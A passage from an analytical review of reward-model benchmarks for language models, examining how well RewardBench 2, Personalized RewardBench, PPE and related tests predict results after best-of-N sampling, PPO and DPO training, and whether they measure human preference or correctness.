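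Jia and colleagues also trained reward models that receive a written criterion, such as a preference for concise answers, and these chose the expected response about 97% of the time. GPT-4o had written the criteria after reading both responses, with instructions to explain why a given one might win. The test therefore measures whether a reward model can match a reason to the response it came from, not how well it predicts people's choices. The same base model, fine-tuned on the votes without criteria, predicted them only 62% to 65% of the time.

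### Personal preferences without personal choices

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can represent individual users. It uses 2,830 questions about art, lifestyle and society, each from a different user and paired with a list of points that user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that covered those points and one that avoided them. Annotators rated how well the responses covered the user's points on a five-point scale. The responses written to cover them scored 4.8 to 4.9, and the others scored about 1.5. Gemini 3 Flash was also the best reward model, and it picked the response that covered the user's points in 72% to 76% of pairs, depending on the topic.

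The users never chose between the responses. More importantly, the reward models aren't given the user's history in the standard test, so they can't tell users apart. Their scores above 50% must come from something that makes the chosen response look better in general. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that personal and universal preferences overlap. They also describe the two responses as equal in general quality, but their annotators rated the chosen ones about half a point higher for relevance and helpfulness. A reward model could therefore do fairly well by picking the more helpful answer.

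Adding the history made most reward models less accurate, probably because they had not been trained on such input. When a separate model first turned the history into a list of likely wishes, accuracy recovered and often passed its original level. This version of the test measures something personal, but with one question per user, it can't show whether a model that has learned a user's preferences on some questions can predict that user's choices on others.

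### Predicting later performance

Most benchmark makers would say none of this matters if the scores identify reward models that work well in use. Malik and colleagues tried 113 reward models in best-of-16 sampling on seven tests, mostly of mathematics, coding, knowledge and reasoning. The correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and the average quality of the answers the models picked was 0.87. Scores in the Focus and Ties domains were less predictive, which the researchers attributed to the seven tests not covering related skills.

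This is good evidence that RewardBench 2 measures a useful ability. The figure may differ for a state-of-the-art system, because the answers came from a fairly weak language model, chosen because stronger ones got too many answers right for the selection to matter much. The correlation is also mostly between two sets of tests with right answers.

The results were different for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model separately with each of 17 reward models, using PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

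| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Language model's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine from the same model family, with matching training prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three trained on reversed preferences | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Five from another family or with other training prompts | 65.6–72.9 | 54.5–58.5 |

Among the nine matched reward models, an improvement of 19 points on the benchmark made no visible difference. The highest-scoring of all 17 models also gave the best results in best-of-16 sampling, but PPO with it barely improved the language model. The correlation between benchmark and PPO results, calculated from the published scores, is 0.72 for all 17 models and −0.72 without the three bad ones. The negative figure reflects which models the researchers happened to include, and is no reason to choose a reward model for its low score. But it does show that a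 benchmark helps little in choosing between decent reward models when their fit with the language model varies. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the training recipe of a top reward model to one's own base model instead of using the top model itself.

Frick and colleagues tested whether benchmarks predict what people will think of the trained language model. They had nine reward models label responses to 8,000 prompts, then used each set of labels to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with direct preference optimization, which learns from a fixed set of preference pairs. They put the copies on Chatbot Arena. After 12,190 votes, the best copy was rated 1216 and the worst 1172, so people would prefer the best about 56% of the time. The original model was rated 1178, and four of the nine reward models brought no improvement over it.

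Accuracy on PPE's human votes best predicted these ratings, with a correlation of 0.77, or 0.80 when the researchers gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories. Accuracy on PPE's correctness half predicted them less well. Measures of whether a reward model ranked 20 existing language models in the right order had almost no predictive value, perhaps because they average away mistakes on individual pairs. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings.

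With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures on the same nine models, so the best one probably looks better than it would on new models. Still, the pattern makes sense, because each measure predicted the kind of success it resembled. A benchmark of right answers predicted later success in the RewardBench 2 study, which defined success mostly as right answers. Frick and colleagues defined success by people's votes, and accuracy on people's votes was the better predictor.

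*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) studied the link in a setting where the true rewards were known. The researchers trained ten reward models on data with different shares of reversed labels. They used each model in turn as the "golden" model, whose scores counted as the true rewards, and the other nine as imperfect proxies. For each proxy, they compared the improvement from optimising against it with the improvement from optimising against the golden model. If the golden score rises from 2 to 5 with the proxy and from 2 to 6 with the golden model, the proxy achieved 75% of the possible gain.

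A proxy's accuracy correlated with this result at 0.75 in best-of-N sampling and 0.64 in PPO. Proxies with similar accuracy sometimes led to very different gains, much as Lai and colleagues found with two generative reward models. Testing on five responses per prompt instead of two improved the prediction slightly, but in PPO the advantage largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for the extra annotation that longer lists require.

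Calibration error barely predicted the result, with rank correlations of 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO. This is a fair reason to ignore calibration for someone who only wants a good scoring function. The study can't show how well any of these reward models describes people, since no people took part, and its reward models differed only in how many labels were reversed.

Ma and colleagues claim a strong link between accuracy on Personalized RewardBench and later performance. They ranked six reward models by benchmark accuracy and by the quality of the responses produced when each model was used for best-of-16 sampling or PPO training. A language model with access to each user's wishes judged the responses. The rank correlations were 0.26 for best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 for PPO, higher than for two rival benchmarks, but with six models a rank correlation needs to reach about 0.89 to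 be significant at the 5% level. They defend the rankings with narrow intervals for each model's accuracy, but those intervals are narrow because the benchmark has many questions, and they don't account for the uncertainty from testing only six models.

Even a high correlation between benchmark scores and later results does not guarantee that the top scorer will be a good choice. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) calculates the most a developer could lose by using an evaluation with a given correlation to pick the best candidate for each task. With 113 candidates, any correlation below 0.987 allows the worst possible loss, so 0.87 guarantees nothing, and neither does 0.80 with nine candidates. Ordinary losses are much smaller. If benchmark scores and later results were both normally distributed with a correlation of 0.87, the top scorer among 113 would on average fall only about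 a third of a standard deviation short of the best. A developer can reasonably use RewardBench 2 to make a shortlist for best-of-N sampling, then test the shortlisted models directly.

### How much of the validation the benchmarks cover

The table below compares the benchmarks with the tests from earlier sections. "Partly" means the benchmark includes a related measurement or data that would support one.

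| Benchmark | Known-preference recovery | Held-out raters | Vote-share calibration | Noise ceiling | Bias separation | Matched feature changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| RM-Bench | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| PPE | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| RMB | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| JudgeBench | No | No | No | No | Partly | No |
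| Personalized RewardBench | Partly | No | No | No | No | Partly |

Personalized RewardBench gets partial credit for recovery because each user's wishes were known in advance, but reward models must infer them from the user's past questions rather than from choices. RewardBench 2 gets partial credit for calibration because of its Ties subset, and for matched changes because of its Precise Instruction Following subset. Benchmarks with verifiable answers provide the outside standard needed to separate bias from real value. They lack human choices on the same pairs, so they can expose a reward model's errors but can't show whether raters make the same ones. They also don't need a noise ceiling, because a perfect model could score 100%.

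PPE comes closest to testing reward models against human judgment. Its votes come from thousands of users, but each user cast fewer than three on average, too few to learn much about any individual. Frick and colleagues report a Brier score, but it measures confidence about the ranking of language models, not about individual pairs of responses. The votes could also be used for an ordinary calibration check on individual pairs. With 2,000 pairs on which a reward model predicts a probability near 70%, the margin of error would be about two percentage points. Estimating a noise ceiling would require new data, because each pair has only one vote.

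Most of these benchmarks were meant to help developers pick a useful reward model, so their partial coverage is not a flaw. Several of the missing tests would not help developers make that choice.

### Correct scores or faithful ones

The case for judging reward models as scoring functions is strongest where raters make mistakes. A faithful model of the raters in the earlier medical example would score the clearer answer higher, despite its wrong dose. A chatbot trained with it would give clear, confident and wrong advice about doses, so a developer should prefer a reward model that favours the answer with the right dose. RewardBench 2 would also score that model higher than the faithful one.

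Frick and colleagues go further and write that "only the downstream LLM performance matters", since reward models are meant for training. But someone still has to decide what good performance is, and they used human votes to measure it. For a funny poem or a letter of condolence, there is no program to check the answer. A benchmark of correct answers doesn't measure how well a reward model judges responses to such requests, so a developer who relies on one assumes that skill at mathematics and fact-checking carries over to matters of taste. The comparison by Jia and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that.

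Developers often cite benchmark accuracy as evidence that reward models represent human preferences. *UXBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of user experience in long conversations, argues that existing benchmarks mainly measure correctness or usefulness for alignment, not whether a reward model captures what different users prefer. This criticism is fair for everything in the table except PPE's human votes. A score of 84% on RewardBench 2 is evidence that a reward model usually picks the right answer out of four, but not that people would agree with its choices, let alone that 84% of them would.

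Accuracy alone also cannot show why a reward model chose correctly. Chen and colleagues trained a reward model that judges two responses on several criteria before choosing one. When they rewarded only correct final choices, the accuracy of those choices rose from 72.8% to 74.9%, but the accuracy of the judgments on individual criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

Developers could gather more than one kind of evidence by collecting human votes on pairs that already have a verified answer. Suppose 25 people each judge 200 pairs from RewardBench 2 without seeing the labels. Where most people choose the wrong response, the developer can see whether the reward model agrees with the verified answer or with the majority. Where most people choose correctly, the vote shares show whether the model's margins are too large. This would take 5,000 votes, fewer than half as many as Frick and colleagues collected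 to compare their trained language models.
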